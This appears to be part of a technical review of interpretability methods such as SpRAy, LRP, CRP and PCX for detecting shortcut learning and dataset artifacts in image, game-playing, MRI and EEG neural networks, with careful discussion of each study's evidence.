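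The digit 1 was the opposite case, with a high τ but comparatively little confusion. This may be because LRP scores depend on the input values as well as the network's weights, so tinted digits can have distinctive maps even if the tint has little effect on the answer.

The test conditions were favourable because the artifact coloured the whole digit in a fifth of the images and the researchers knew how many clusters to look for. A small watermark in 2% of a class would be a harder test.

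### Checking the ranking on ImageNet

Nobody knows all the artifacts in ImageNet, so Anders and colleagues looked for likely ones by hand in the 20 classes with the highest τ, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. They relied on the official class descriptions and their own understanding of the images.

Here, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a class with a likely artifact has a higher τ than a class without one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random ranking about 0.5. The AUC was high among the top 20 classes and close to chance in the other two samples.

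The researchers concluded that a high τ is an excellent indicator of an artifact but that a low τ does not guarantee a clean class. The second claim is secure because at least one of the 20 lowest-scoring classes had a likely artifact. Otherwise, an AUC could not have been computed for those 20, since it requires classes both with and without likely artifacts.

The random sample is a reason for more caution about the first half, because its classes came from the whole range of scores and τ was almost no guide to which of them had artifacts. The ranking can therefore help an analyst choose the first few classes to inspect, but it doesn't provide a score below which it is safe to stop. The judgments also concerned only the images, so they did not establish that the network used each suspected feature.

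### Artifacts compared with backdoors

A simpler search might skip relevance maps and look for images with unusual activations. *Spectral Signature*, a method by Tran and colleagues for finding backdoors, works this way. It takes the hidden activations $a(x_i)$ of all images with a given label, computes their mean $\bar{a}$ and finds the direction *v* along which they vary most. Each image then gets an outlier score:

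$$s_i = \big((a(x_i)-\bar{a})\cdot v\big)^2$$

Images with the highest scores are the most likely to be poisoned. Anders and colleagues tried the method on their two versions of CIFAR-10, both with the same grey patch. The AUC for separating patched images from clean ones was 1.0 in the backdoor version, a perfect ranking, but barely above 0.5 in the artifact version.

The mislabelled frogs and ships in the backdoor version differ greatly from real aeroplanes, whereas the patched images in the artifact version are aeroplanes like the rest. The direction of greatest variation in that version probably reflects ordinary differences between aeroplane pictures, and the patch has little effect on it.

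This experiment shows that a very good backdoor detector can fail on an artifact. It is weaker evidence about SpRAy, because the researchers did not report running SpRAy on the same images. They also gave accuracies only for clean images (49.1% for the network trained with the artifact and 46.6% for the one trained with the backdoor), so it is unclear how much the first network used the patch, or whether it learned a shortcut at all.

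### Following one concept across classes

Later searches use the relevance of whole channels. A channel often responds to a recognisable *concept*, such as fur or lettering. Adding up the relevance within a channel gives one number for the concept's contribution to a prediction, wherever it appeared in the image. This removes the problem that shifting positions cause for pixel maps.

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, introduced a way to trace such a contribution back to the pixels. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) changes the LRP rule by adding a switch $m_j$:

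$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, m_j\, R_j$$

The switch is 1 for units in the chosen channels and 0 for the other units in that layer. Relevance flows back only through the chosen channels, so the heatmap shows only their contribution to the prediction. The analyst works out what a channel responds to by looking at the images in which it had the most relevance. Choosing images by the channel's activation instead can mislead, because a channel may respond strongly to something the network does not use for its answer.

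Achtibat and colleagues began with an ImageNet picture of a safe. Its heatmap had a horizontal band of relevance where a watermark crossed the image. They identified the channels with the most relevance in the band, then looked for the classes in which one of these channels, number 361, was most relevant. The channel helped to recognise several other classes whose images had similar watermarks, including "mop", "screw" and "can opener". It also had legitimate uses, such as detecting a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web.

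SpRAy examines one class at a time, so it cannot link traces of the same artifact in different classes. The inverse search can, so it is a useful second step after SpRAy has found a suspicious cluster. However, it needs a starting point, and in this case someone had to notice the band in a single heatmap.

### Prototypes from clustered concept relevances

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, went back to clustering, but with channel relevances in place of pixel maps. Their method, Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), collects the channel relevances of each prediction in a vector ν. It then models the vectors of a class as a mixture of bell-shaped distributions:

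$$p(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i, \Sigma_i)$$

Each component *i* has a centre $\mu_i$, a covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$ that describes its spread, and a weight $\lambda_i$, where the weights add up to 1. The centre is a *prototype*, a typical way of predicting the class, and the analyst can view the training image closest to it. For a new prediction, a low value of $p(\nu)$ signals unusual behaviour, and the difference $\nu - \mu_i$ shows which concepts the network used more or less than usual.

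For the ImageNet class "carton", the most characteristic concept of the prototype was a watermark in Chinese characters. The researchers also found an outlying cluster of cartons with cats inside, where the network used features of the cats as evidence for "carton". When they increased the number of prototypes, a separate prototype represented the cats.

τ could miss a shortcut like the watermark. If a network uses an artifact on nearly every image of a class, the maps may form one even cloud, which gives a low τ. An analyst can still see the artifact by inspecting typical predictions as well as outliers.

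Dreyer and colleagues also compared relevances with activations, which is relevant to why Spectral Signature failed. They fitted one prototype to each of eight related animal classes and assigned held-out images to the most likely prototype. The table gives the share of correct assignments in three networks, averaged over several layers. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

| Scores used | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
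|---|---|---|---|
| LRP relevances, ε-rule | 56.4% | 66.5% | 71.3% |
| LRP relevances, several rules combined | 42.3% | 56.5% | 50.2% |
| Mean activations | 24.8% | 41.6% | 36.1% |

Relevances did better in all three networks, probably because they leave out much of what a network detects but does not use for the class. The propagation rule also made a large difference. A combination of rules, which often gives clearer heatmaps, did worse than the ε-rule alone. However, the test measured how well the prototypes separate animal classes, and separating images with and without an artifact may be harder.

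PCX also has difficulty with rare artifacts. Dreyer and colleagues note that its covariance estimates become unstable when there are few images. The covariance matrix for a layer with 512 channels has 131,328 distinct entries, but an artifact in 2% of a class of 1,300 images appears in only 26 of them. The analyst must also choose the number of prototypes. More prototypes distinguish strategies more finely, but they change more when the analyst fits them to different parts of the data.

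### Can explanations reveal a shortcut nobody suspects?

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) objected more generally that published successes often involve an artifact the researchers already had in mind. Someone who doesn't know what to look for may learn much less from the same heatmaps.

To test this, they trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs, adding one of three artifacts to a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They confirmed that the networks used the artifact by adding it to images that a network had placed in other classes. A "spurious" model reclassified more than 85% of these images as the artifact's class, while a "normal" model reclassified fewer than 10%.

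The researchers compared heatmaps from four attribution methods: input gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. They used a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1, and they treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. The results for the tag on hand X-rays illustrate the main findings:

- **Known artifact.** On tagged images, the spurious model's heatmaps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map with all the relevance on the tag. A person who knew about the tag could confirm that the model used it.
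- **Unknown artifact.** On untagged images, the researchers compared the spurious model's heatmaps with those of the normal model. The similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for Guided Backprop. They concluded that the heatmaps would not alert a user to the tag.
- **False alarms.** On tagged images, even the normal model's heatmaps had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal map. The tag could look important when the model did not use it.

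The blurred background was hard to detect even when the researchers tested for it directly.

They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants who were not warned about artifacts gave the spurious model a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three types of explanation tested, so the explanations raised doubts but did not lead them to reject the model. Among those who were warned, only the group using TCAV, which measures a model's sensitivity to concepts that the user names, rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

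### How far the objection applies to SpRAy

In their result for unknown artifacts, Adebayo and colleagues assumed that a user who does not know the artifact sees heatmaps only for images without it. SpRAy usually avoids this restriction because it takes all the available images of a class, including any with the artifact that nobody has noticed. Clustering can then group these images for inspection. The result applies more fully when the analyst has no images with the artifact, for example because the model's developer has not released the training data.

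The false alarms are a more serious problem for SpRAy. If heatmaps highlight a tag that the network does not use, the tagged images can still form a cluster, and the analyst may wrongly infer a shortcut. The study did not test LRP, but a user study by Achtibat and colleagues found a similar weakness in CRP, which is based on LRP. Participants knew that the artifact was a black border and had to decide whether it had affected a prediction. With CRP explanations, they recognised 89.1% of the cases in which it had, but only 72.6% of those in which it had not. CRP had the best results of the five methods in the user study. With Integrated Gradients, the figures were 53.7% and 49.7%, close to guessing.

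Blur is difficult because it has no distinct shape or position, so a person may not recognise it in a heatmap even if the blurred images form a cluster. Channel relevances may help. Dreyer and colleagues found channels that responded to blur and were relevant to several ImageNet classes, including "Windsor tie", which has many low-resolution training images. This evidence is encouraging but informal, because they did not plant the blur and measure how often their method found it.

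Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied to the objection by replacing the human observer with a neural network classifier. For each artifact, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not, using simple pictures of geometric shapes. They then trained the classifier to tell the two kinds of model apart from their heatmaps, using 70 models of each kind, and tested it on the other 30 of each.

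On 3dshapes, a dataset of three-dimensional objects, the second network was right at least 98% of the time, even for images that had no artifact and belonged to unaffected classes. On dSprites, which contains flat shapes, its accuracy on such images was 59–69%, compared with 50% for guessing. People could see no obvious sign of the shortcut in many of these heatmaps, so heatmaps can contain information about an unseen artifact that people would miss.

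This cannot yet be used to find unknown artifacts, because the second network learned from dozens of models with the same artifact. An analyst who does not already suspect an artifact has no such examples. SpRAy cannot easily use this information either, because it compares the maps of different images within one model.

### A search without clustered relevance maps

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes without clustering relevance maps. They started from the last hidden layer. If unit *j* has activation $\phi_j(x)$ and its connection to class *k* has weight $w_{kj}$, the class score is

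$$f_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k$$

The products $w_{kj}\phi_j(x)$ are the units' contributions to the score. Apart from the bias $b_k$, they equal the relevances that the basic LRP rule would assign to this layer. The starting point is therefore close to hidden-layer SpRAy, but the researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the contributions vary most among the training images of a class.

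For each of the 128 directions with the most variation, they started with a plain grey picture and changed its pixels to increase that direction's contribution to the class score. The network had to be trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because an ordinary network would have produced meaningless noise. They kept the ten directions whose pictures the network assigned to the class with the most confidence. A person then looked at each picture, the five training images with the largest contributions and their heatmaps. For example, if the picture for "hummingbird" showed a bird feeder and no bird, the feeder was probably enough to trigger the prediction.

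Labelling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained. For each of 100 of these features, the researchers collected 75 real photographs that showed the feature without the class object. They included a photograph only if at least two of four classifiers assigned it to the class. The collection therefore shows that these features can trigger a wrong prediction in real images and in more than one network, but not how often a randomly chosen picture of, for example, a bird feeder would do so.

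In the earlier analysis by Anders and colleagues, the τ ranking covered all 1,000 classes, but people judged only about a tenth of them. Neuhaus and colleagues understate the scope of that analysis when they describe it as limited to a few features in a subset of 100 classes. At 45 seconds per class, a person can look at every class, so the unreliable middle of a ranking no longer matters.

The faster search looks for features that are sufficient to trigger a class by themselves, so it can miss an artifact that only strengthens a correct prediction. It also relies on principal component analysis, which measures variation around the class average. A watermark that contributed equally to every image of a class would cause no variation, so this search would miss it, as τ would.

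The number of artifacts found also depends heavily on the criteria. Neuhaus and colleagues note that an earlier search of ImageNet accepted weaker evidence and counted 630 spurious features in 357 classes, yet it missed the hummingbird's feeder.

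## Shortcuts found in benchmark and medical models

Researchers have confirmed that models rely on some of the best-known artifacts by adding or removing them and checking whether the model's answer changed. For others, the evidence comes mainly from heatmaps.

### Source tags on horse photographs

Lapuschkin and colleagues first noticed the source tags in PASCAL VOC by reading individual heatmaps. On some horse photographs, the neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap highlighted a tag in the lower left corner. The researchers then searched the dataset and found that such tags were distinctive of the horse photographs. When SpRAy later grouped the tagged photographs, it recovered an artifact the researchers already knew about.

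They confirmed the shortcut by editing photographs. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" but left the neural network's score almost unchanged. This comparison is useful because cutting out a tag also damages the picture, and damage alone might have lowered the score. The researchers also pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari that the Fisher vector classifier had correctly labelled as a car, and its answer changed to "horse".

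Lapuschkin and colleagues expected this classifier to fail at detecting horses in the real world. That is likely where it relies on the tag, but four-fifths of the horse photographs have no tag, so it must recognise those in some other way. In SpRAy's other two clusters, the classifier appeared to rely on horses with riders, which is at least partly sensible, and on show-jumping hurdles. A classifier that needs hurdles would miss a horse in a field. The tag is a proven shortcut, but the hurdles are only a plausible one because the main paper describes no test in which the researchers added or removed them.

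### Padding around aeroplanes

The neural network relied on the padding around non-square photographs and did not use the source tag. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, presumably because it continued the sky, and the network learned to use it as evidence for "aeroplane".

The researchers had already inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand without noticing the effect of the border padding. They found it only after SpRAy showed large eigengaps for "aeroplane", which led them to look at the clusters in that class. When they changed how the software filled the borders, the network's output changed strongly, confirming that the padding affected the answer.

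The padding is the best example in PASCAL VOC of what clustering adds. Adebayo and colleagues object that researchers often already have the artifact in mind, but this objection applies only to the source tag, not to the padding.

### Strategies in two Atari games

Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied neural networks that had learned to play Atari video games from the screen image. These networks learn by trying actions and receiving points rather than from labelled examples, so a high score can hide an unwanted strategy much as high accuracy can.

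In Pinball, the network scored better than human players. After long training, its heatmaps focused on a few high-scoring switches and gave no noticeable relevance to the flippers, the levers that hit the ball. This led the researchers to examine its games, where they found that it never used the flippers. It moved the ball over a switch four times to activate a score multiplier, then kept nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch indefinitely. A real pinball machine "tilts" and ends the turn after a few strong movements, but the network had learned to stay below the Atari game's threshold.

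The recorded play is good evidence that the network used this strategy. It is less clear that the strategy is a shortcut, because nudging does earn points in the Atari game, so the network did not depend on an accidental correlation. But the strategy would fail on a real pinball table, or if the game's developers changed the tilt rule.

In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The researchers measured how the relevance of different objects in the game changed as the network trained. They divided the mean relevance of an object's pixels by the mean relevance of all pixels on the screen, so a value above 1 means the object mattered more than an average part of the screen. They averaged the results over six training runs. The network first learned to follow the ball, and the paddle became more relevant as the network learned to aim. Later, the relevance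 moved to the corners of the playing field, where the network had learned to dig a tunnel through the bricks. Good human players also dig tunnels, so here the relevance maps revealed a sensible strategy.

The researchers also applied SpRAy to both games to get an overview of the networks' strategies. However, the discoveries about nudging and tunnels came from people reading individual heatmaps and following them over time, so these discoveries are better evidence for relevance maps than for clustering.

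### Ten suspected artifacts in ImageNet

After their search of ImageNet, Anders and colleagues tested most of the artifacts they suspected in VGG-16 in one of two ways.

In the more direct test, the researchers copied an artifact, such as a watermark, and pasted it into every validation image from a subset of 100 classes. If the network relied on the artifact, its accuracy should fall, because it would tend to assign other objects to the artifact's class. For artifacts that are hard to paste, they used images with and without the artifact to estimate a direction in the network's hidden activations, then shifted the activations of all the validation images in that direction.

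| Class | Suspected artifact | Test | Effect on the uncorrected network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw puzzle | Outlines of the puzzle pieces | Pasted into images | Accuracy collapsed |
| Carton | Chinese characters across the centre | Pasted into images | Clear loss of accuracy |
| Carton | Small watermark in Latin letters, bottom right | Pasted into images | Weak |
| Garbage truck | Watermark, bottom left | Pasted into images | Very small |
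| Stole | Rounded picture corners | Pasted into images | Very small |
| Stole | Head of a mannequin | Both | Small when pasted, large when added to activations |
| Mountain bike | Grey border with a watermark | Added to activations | Large loss of accuracy |
| Ocarina | Coloured pattern | Added to activations | Large loss of accuracy |
| Laptop | Lid shown from one fixed angle | Added to activations | Scores shifted towards "laptop" |
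| Swimming trunks | Men's upper bodies | Heatmaps only | Not measured |

A clear cluster isn't enough to establish a shortcut, as the garbage truck class shows. One group of its images lay far from the rest in the UMAP plot, and all of them had the same watermark, which had high relevance in their heatmaps. Yet pasting the watermark into other images hardly affected the network, which surprised the researchers. The heatmaps may have exaggerated the watermark's importance, or it may strengthen the answer "garbage truck" when a truck is visible but be too weak to override a different object. One could test this by removing the watermark from the truck images and measuring how far the score for "garbage truck" falls.

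The two watermarks on cartons also had different effects. The Chinese characters, which Dreyer and colleagues also found, cover the centre of the picture. The small Latin-letter watermark from the trading site Alibaba occurs in many ImageNet classes, so it is weak evidence of an image's class. It is also near the edge, so random cropping during training would often have cut it off.

The jigsaw pattern had the strongest effect of the pasted artifacts, but it is doubtful whether it should count as one. Many images in this class show an ordinary picture, such as a panda, divided into puzzle pieces. The researchers acknowledge that for many images the pattern is the only feature that defines the class. A person would use it too. The test shows that the network depends on the pattern, but whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants the class to mean.

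Accuracy can also fall because a pattern that covers the whole image hides parts of the original object, so the network might make mistakes even if it did not associate the pattern with any class. Knowing how many of the wrong answers were "jigsaw puzzle" would help distinguish these causes. The test with the Ferrari was more informative about the cause, because the new answer was the class associated with the tag.

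Anders and colleagues examined a cluster of pictures in the class "stole" (a kind of shawl) in which mannequins wear the garment and the heatmaps highlight the mannequins' heads. At an intermediate layer, they added the direction estimated for the heads. With scores scaled so that the largest one for each image had a size of 1, the average score for the correct class fell from 0.91 to 0.48 and the score for "stole" rose from 0.11 to 0.53. The network therefore uses this direction as evidence for stoles. But heatmaps for the direction showed that, at this layer, it responded to the garment as well as the head, so part of the shift could come from adding features of a stole, which would not be a shortcut.

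It is similarly unclear whether the laptop lids are a shortcut. When the researchers added the direction for the lids at either of two hidden layers, the average score for "laptop" overtook the score for the correct class. At the input layer, both scores fell. The direction affects the network's predictions, but a lid is part of a laptop. The network would be using a shortcut if it depended on the one angle that all the pictures in the cluster share.

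It can be difficult to identify the artifact. Every picture of a stole with rounded corners also contains the same person and the same blue stole, so comparing these pictures with the rest of the class cannot separate the corners from the person or the garment. When the researchers pasted only the corners into other images, accuracy hardly changed.

The evidence is weakest for the upper bodies in "swimming trunks", which appeared only in the class's third most separable cluster. Heatmaps from a deep layer suggest that the network represents upper bodies as a distinct feature. However, Anders and colleagues do not report testing whether the network's answer changes when a body appears without trunks or trunks appear without a body, so it is only a reasonable suspicion that the network uses upper bodies as a shortcut.

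### Coloured bandages in skin images

ISIC 2019 is a collection of close-up photographs of skin lesions for training diagnostic models. Some of the photographs show a colourful bandage next to the lesion. These bandages appear only in the largest class, "melanocytic nevus" (a common mole), which is harmless. If a network learned that a bandage means "harmless", it could miss a skin cancer with a bandage next to it.

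Anders and colleagues use this artifact to test their corrections. They describe it as a known problem and did not discover it with SpRAy. They trained a VGG-16 network, pretrained on ImageNet, on the collection, and it classified 82.15% of the held-out images correctly.

The researchers tested whether the network used the bandages by estimating a direction for bandages and adding it to the network's activations. Adding it at a deep layer raised the average probability of "melanocytic nevus" from 0.51 to 0.94 and sharply lowered the probability of the correct class. Heatmaps for this direction highlighted the bandages precisely and gave the moles little or no positive relevance. These results are fairly strong evidence that the network treats bandages as a sign of a harmless mole.

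The result depended heavily on the layer. At an intermediate layer, the probability of a mole also rose to 0.94, but the heatmaps for the direction were less precise and sometimes highlighted the mole itself. At the input, adding the direction reduced the probability to 0.00, but a bandage should raise it if the network uses bandages as evidence for a mole. A single direction in pixel values cannot describe bandages that vary in colour, shape and position.

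The researchers did not report pasting a bandage onto a photograph of a melanoma. That test would show directly whether and how much a real bandage changes the diagnosis. Adding a direction to every image may have a much larger effect than a bandage at the edge of one photograph.

### Shirt collars in photographs of faces

Adience is a collection of everyday photographs of faces, labelled by age and gender. Many of the people labelled "male" wear shirt collars, but few of those labelled "female" do. Anders and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network to predict the gender label, and it reached 94.02% accuracy on held-out photographs. A network that uses collars could be unfair to women who wear them.

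Researchers had previously used LRP to find some of the biases in models trained on Adience. For the new study, Anders and colleagues selected photographs of men with and without collars by hand. The shirt collar is therefore another artifact that people chose before the test, so this test does not show that SpRAy would have found it.

Adding the estimated collar direction at a deep layer raised the average probability of "male" from 0.51 to 0.94. However, the heatmaps showed that the direction also responded to uncovered ears, which previous work had identified as another feature that networks associate with men. Collars and visible ears often occur together in photographs of men, so comparing men with and without collars picks up both.

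The direction was even less reliable in photographs of women. It responded to the outline of long hair in one picture and to a pearl necklace in another. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the network associates a group of features, including collars, with men, but it does not establish how much of the effect comes from the collar.

### Alzheimer's disease and the outline of the brain

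Two studies from 2025 applied SpRAy to networks that detect Alzheimer's disease in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans. Before classifying such scans, researchers often use software to remove everything except the brain, a step called *skull-stripping*. This usually improves accuracy, but it also creates a sharp edge around the brain that was not in the original scan.

*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) used 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 scans from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. The scans came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large North American research collection. Each person's scans all went into the same part of the data, so the networks could not succeed by recognising individuals.

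The researchers trained some networks on *binarised* scans to test whether the networks used the texture of the brain tissue or only its shape. In these scans, every point brighter than a threshold becomes white and every other point becomes black, which removes the contrast between grey and white matter. They used three thresholds, each with and without skull-stripping, and trained up to 30 networks for each type of image. They also tested the networks on scans from their own hospital in Graz, Austria. The table gives the average accuracy. Guessing would be right about half the time.

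| Type of image | ADNI, skull kept | ADNI, skull removed | Graz, skull kept | Graz, skull removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full grey scale | 71.1% | 81.6% | 72.3% | 72.9% |
| Binarised, low threshold | about 63% | 78.1% | 52.5% | 58.5% |
| Binarised, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% | 51.9% | 52.2% |
| Binarised, high threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% | 69.5% | about 68% |

On the ADNI data, networks trained on skull-stripped scans binarised to black and white shapes did almost as well as networks trained on the full skull-stripped scans. In the heatmaps for the skull-stripped scans, most of the relevance was at the edge of the brain. The two groups of networks also had fairly similar heatmaps, with a correlation of 0.58 at the low threshold. Tinauer and colleagues concluded that the networks mainly used the volume and outline of the brain, and that skull-stripping had encouraged this.

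The results from Graz support the concern about skull-stripping. With full grey-scale images, removing the skull improved accuracy by more than ten percentage points on ADNI but by less than one point on the new data from Graz. Skull-stripping also shifted the measured brain sizes in Graz relative to ADNI, which would distort the predictions of a network that relies on size. But skull-stripping cannot fully explain the drop in accuracy, because two kinds of network trained on binarised scans with the skull intact also fell to about 52%.

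There are two reasons to be careful about calling this a proven shortcut. First, each type of image had its own networks. The experiment proves that shape is enough to reach this accuracy, but a network trained on full scans might still use texture when it is available. A more direct test would change the outline or texture of the images given to a single trained network. Second, Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and doctors use brain volume as a marker, so the outline is partly a sign of the disease and partly a product of the software, unlike a watermark, which is unrelated to the object in the picture.

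SpRAy played only a small part in the main finding. The researchers clustered the heatmaps from all eight types of image, but the clusters matched the diagnosis only for scans binarised at the high threshold with the skull kept. One group of mostly patient predictions had distinct relevance in the left insular cortex, a region deep in the side of the brain. A similar group also had relevance in the skull, where signs of Alzheimer's disease would not be expected. The researchers did not test whether changing the skull affected these predictions. For the ordinary skull-stripped scans, the evidence about the outline came from the average heatmaps and the comparison of accuracies.

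*Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) used a different kind of scan, an R2\* map. Its values are closely related to the amount of iron in grey matter. In people with Alzheimer's disease, iron often increases in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. The study used 226 scans from 117 patients and 226 scans from 219 healthy people.

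One network used the original maps and had an average accuracy of 64.2%. A second used skull-stripped maps and reached 77.0%. A third used the original maps, but its training penalized relevance outside the brain, and it reached 75.9%. The difference between the last two was not significant, so a developer could not choose between them on accuracy alone.

For the network with the penalty, one cluster of heatmaps contained only patients and had more relevance in the right basal ganglia than in the left. Another contained mostly healthy people and had equal relevance on both sides. A third, mixed cluster had relevance around the left basal ganglia. For the skull-stripped network, the clusters seemed to reflect the shape and volume of the brain and did not match the diagnosis.

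Because people's brains differ in size and shape, the researchers clustered the relevance maps twice, once in their original form and once after warping them to fit a standard brain. The clusters that matched the diagnosis appeared only after warping, whereas the skull-stripped network's clusters merged. Warping can thus make an anatomical pattern easier to find while hiding a shortcut that depends on brain size or position, so an analyst who suspects both would need to cluster both versions.

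The researchers consider the network with the penalty more meaningful, and the relevance in the basal ganglia fits what doctors know about iron. But an artifact found only in patients' scans could also produce clusters that match the diagnosis, so such clusters alone are not evidence of a sound strategy. The researchers did not intervene, for example by changing the iron-related values in the basal ganglia, so their conclusions about both networks remain suggestive.

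### Eye movements in brain recordings

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026) applied LRP to LaBraM, a transformer pretrained on 2,500 hours of EEG recordings, in *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*. They combined the relevance maps of all the test recordings into one map for each trained network and compared these maps by eye instead of using SpRAy. Combining the maps makes the typical strategy easy to see, but it could hide a shortcut that affects only a few recordings.

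In one task, the network had to identify which fist a person was closing or imagining closing. The researchers trained it five times. Two of the resulting networks were more than 70% accurate on new people, and the other three did little better than guessing. In those three, most of the relevance was at the electrodes around the eyes. The researchers suggest that people looked towards the marker on the left or right of the screen that told them which fist to use, and that the networks learned these eye movements. This explanation is incomplete, because consistent eye movements should also have improved accuracy on new people.

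In the successful networks, the relevant electrodes were at the sides of the head, as one might expect for a task about left and right. But the outermost of these were closer to brain areas associated with eye movements than to those that control the hands. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues therefore removed ten electrodes from this region and trained 20 new networks. Their median accuracy was 53.0%, compared with 73.6% for 20 networks with all the electrodes. This confirms that the networks needed signals from the region that the relevance maps had highlighted, but it does not prove that the signals came from eye movements, since electrodes there can pick up activity from several sources.

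## Testing a suspected shortcut and estimating its direction in the network

To find out whether a network depends on the feature that a cluster's images share, the analyst has to change that feature and record the effect on the output.

### Measuring the effect of an artifact

Anders and colleagues describe the change with an *artifact model* *h*, a function that turns a clean input into one with the artifact. For a watermark, *h* can blend the watermark into each pixel *p*:

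$$h(x)_p = (1-\alpha_p)\,x_p + \alpha_p z_p$$

Here $z_p$ is the colour of the watermark and $\alpha_p$ its opacity, which is zero everywhere outside the watermark. The sensitivity of the network *f* is the average change in its output over the clean inputs $X^-$:

$$S = \frac{1}{|X^-|}\sum_{x \in X^-} \lVert f(h(x)) - f(x) \rVert$$

The analyst can also start from inputs that contain the artifact and use a model to remove it. Removal is harder because an opaque watermark replaces the original pixels, which the model then has to estimate. But removal can reveal an artifact that only strengthens correct answers, as the watermark on garbage trucks may do.

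*S* measures the size of the change, not which class gained. Suppose a network gives a picture of a lamp probabilities of 0.8 for "lamp", 0.1 for "carton" and 0.1 for "mop". Pasting in a watermark from the carton class changes them to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, a change of size 0.57. If "mop" had gained the 0.4 instead, the size would be the same, but the result would not suggest a link between the watermark and cartons. The score of the artifact's own class is therefore worth recording too. A meaningless patch the same size as the watermark is a useful control.

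A test that needs no image editing is to compare the average outputs for images that already have the artifact with those for images that lack it. Anders and colleagues point out that this comparison may be inconclusive when there are few images, and that it gives no result for individual images. The two sets may also differ in ways other than the artifact.

### Accuracy on clean and poisoned images

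For a classifier, the easiest test to interpret compares accuracy on a clean test set with accuracy on the same set with the artifact in every image. Ordinary test accuracy is a poor substitute. On the coloured digits, the uncorrected networks did only about 0.02% better when the colour appeared in its usual place than when it was absent. But when Anders and colleagues coloured every test image, some networks' accuracy fell to about 10%, the same as always giving one answer when there are ten classes.

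In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) found that a network can learn a shortcut from very few examples. They added a printed timestamp to 1% of the melanoma photographs in the ISIC 2019 skin image collection. When every test image had the timestamp, the accuracy of a VGG-16 network fell from 82% to 28%. The accuracy of ResNet-18 fell from 84% to 54%, and that of EfficientNet-B0 from 87% to 55%.

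The same researchers ran a more direct test than Anders and colleagues had, cutting real bandages out of ISIC photographs and pasting them onto test images. Accuracy fell from 84% to 79% for ResNet-18 and from 87% to 82% for EfficientNet-B0. Anders and colleagues had added an estimated bandage direction to the activations of a deep layer, which lowered the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.11. The comparison is imperfect, because the earlier test used a different network, VGG-16, and the software that located the bandages made errors. But it suggests that shifting the activations can greatly overstate the effect of a real bandage.

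### When the test and the correction use the same direction

A *concept activation vector* (CAV) is a direction in a layer's activations that points from clean images to images with the artifact. For artifacts that are hard to paste into images, such as mannequin heads, Anders and colleagues poisoned the test data by adding the CAV to the activations of every test image.

This test becomes circular if the correction uses the same CAV. Projective ClArC, for example, removes whatever lies along the CAV, so it also removes what the test added, whether or not the CAV represents the artifact. Suppose a layer has two units and the CAV is (0, 1). The test adds 5 to the second unit, changing the activations from (2, 3) to (2, 8). A correction that always sets the second unit to 1 gives (2, 1) in both cases. The correction would pass the test even if the second unit responded to moles instead of bandages.

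In the skin images, for example, the bandage direction estimated at the input layer was wrong, since adding it reduced the probability of a mole to zero. The correction still brought that probability back to 0.54, close to its original value, and raised the probability of the correct class from 0.38 to 0.83. High accuracy after correction on images altered this way shows only that the network has stopped responding to the CAV.

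Anders and colleagues therefore also check whether adding the CAV raises the score of the artifact's class. This check rules out the CAV from the input layer, but it cannot distinguish a bandage from any other feature that the network associates with moles. To make that distinction, they compute relevance maps for the CAV itself. They cut the network off after the chosen layer, attach the linear classifier that produced the CAV, and use LRP to propagate its score back to the pixels. The heatmap shows which pixels the classifier used to detect the artifact. For digits coloured blue, most of the relevance was correctly in the red and green channels, which are the ones that change when a white digit turns blue.

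The heatmaps are only a partial remedy, because a person has to judge a few examples by eye, and relevance on a feature can be misleading, as it may have been for the garbage trucks. The heatmaps also show how the classifier *detects* the artifact, which can differ from how the artifact *changes* the activations.

It is better to put the artifact into the pixels where possible. When Anders and colleagues coloured the digits, networks corrected with the estimated CAVs did better than uncorrected ones on the poisoned images. Networks corrected with random directions did considerably worse, so this test can reveal a wrong direction.

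### Testing for a shortcut across a dataset

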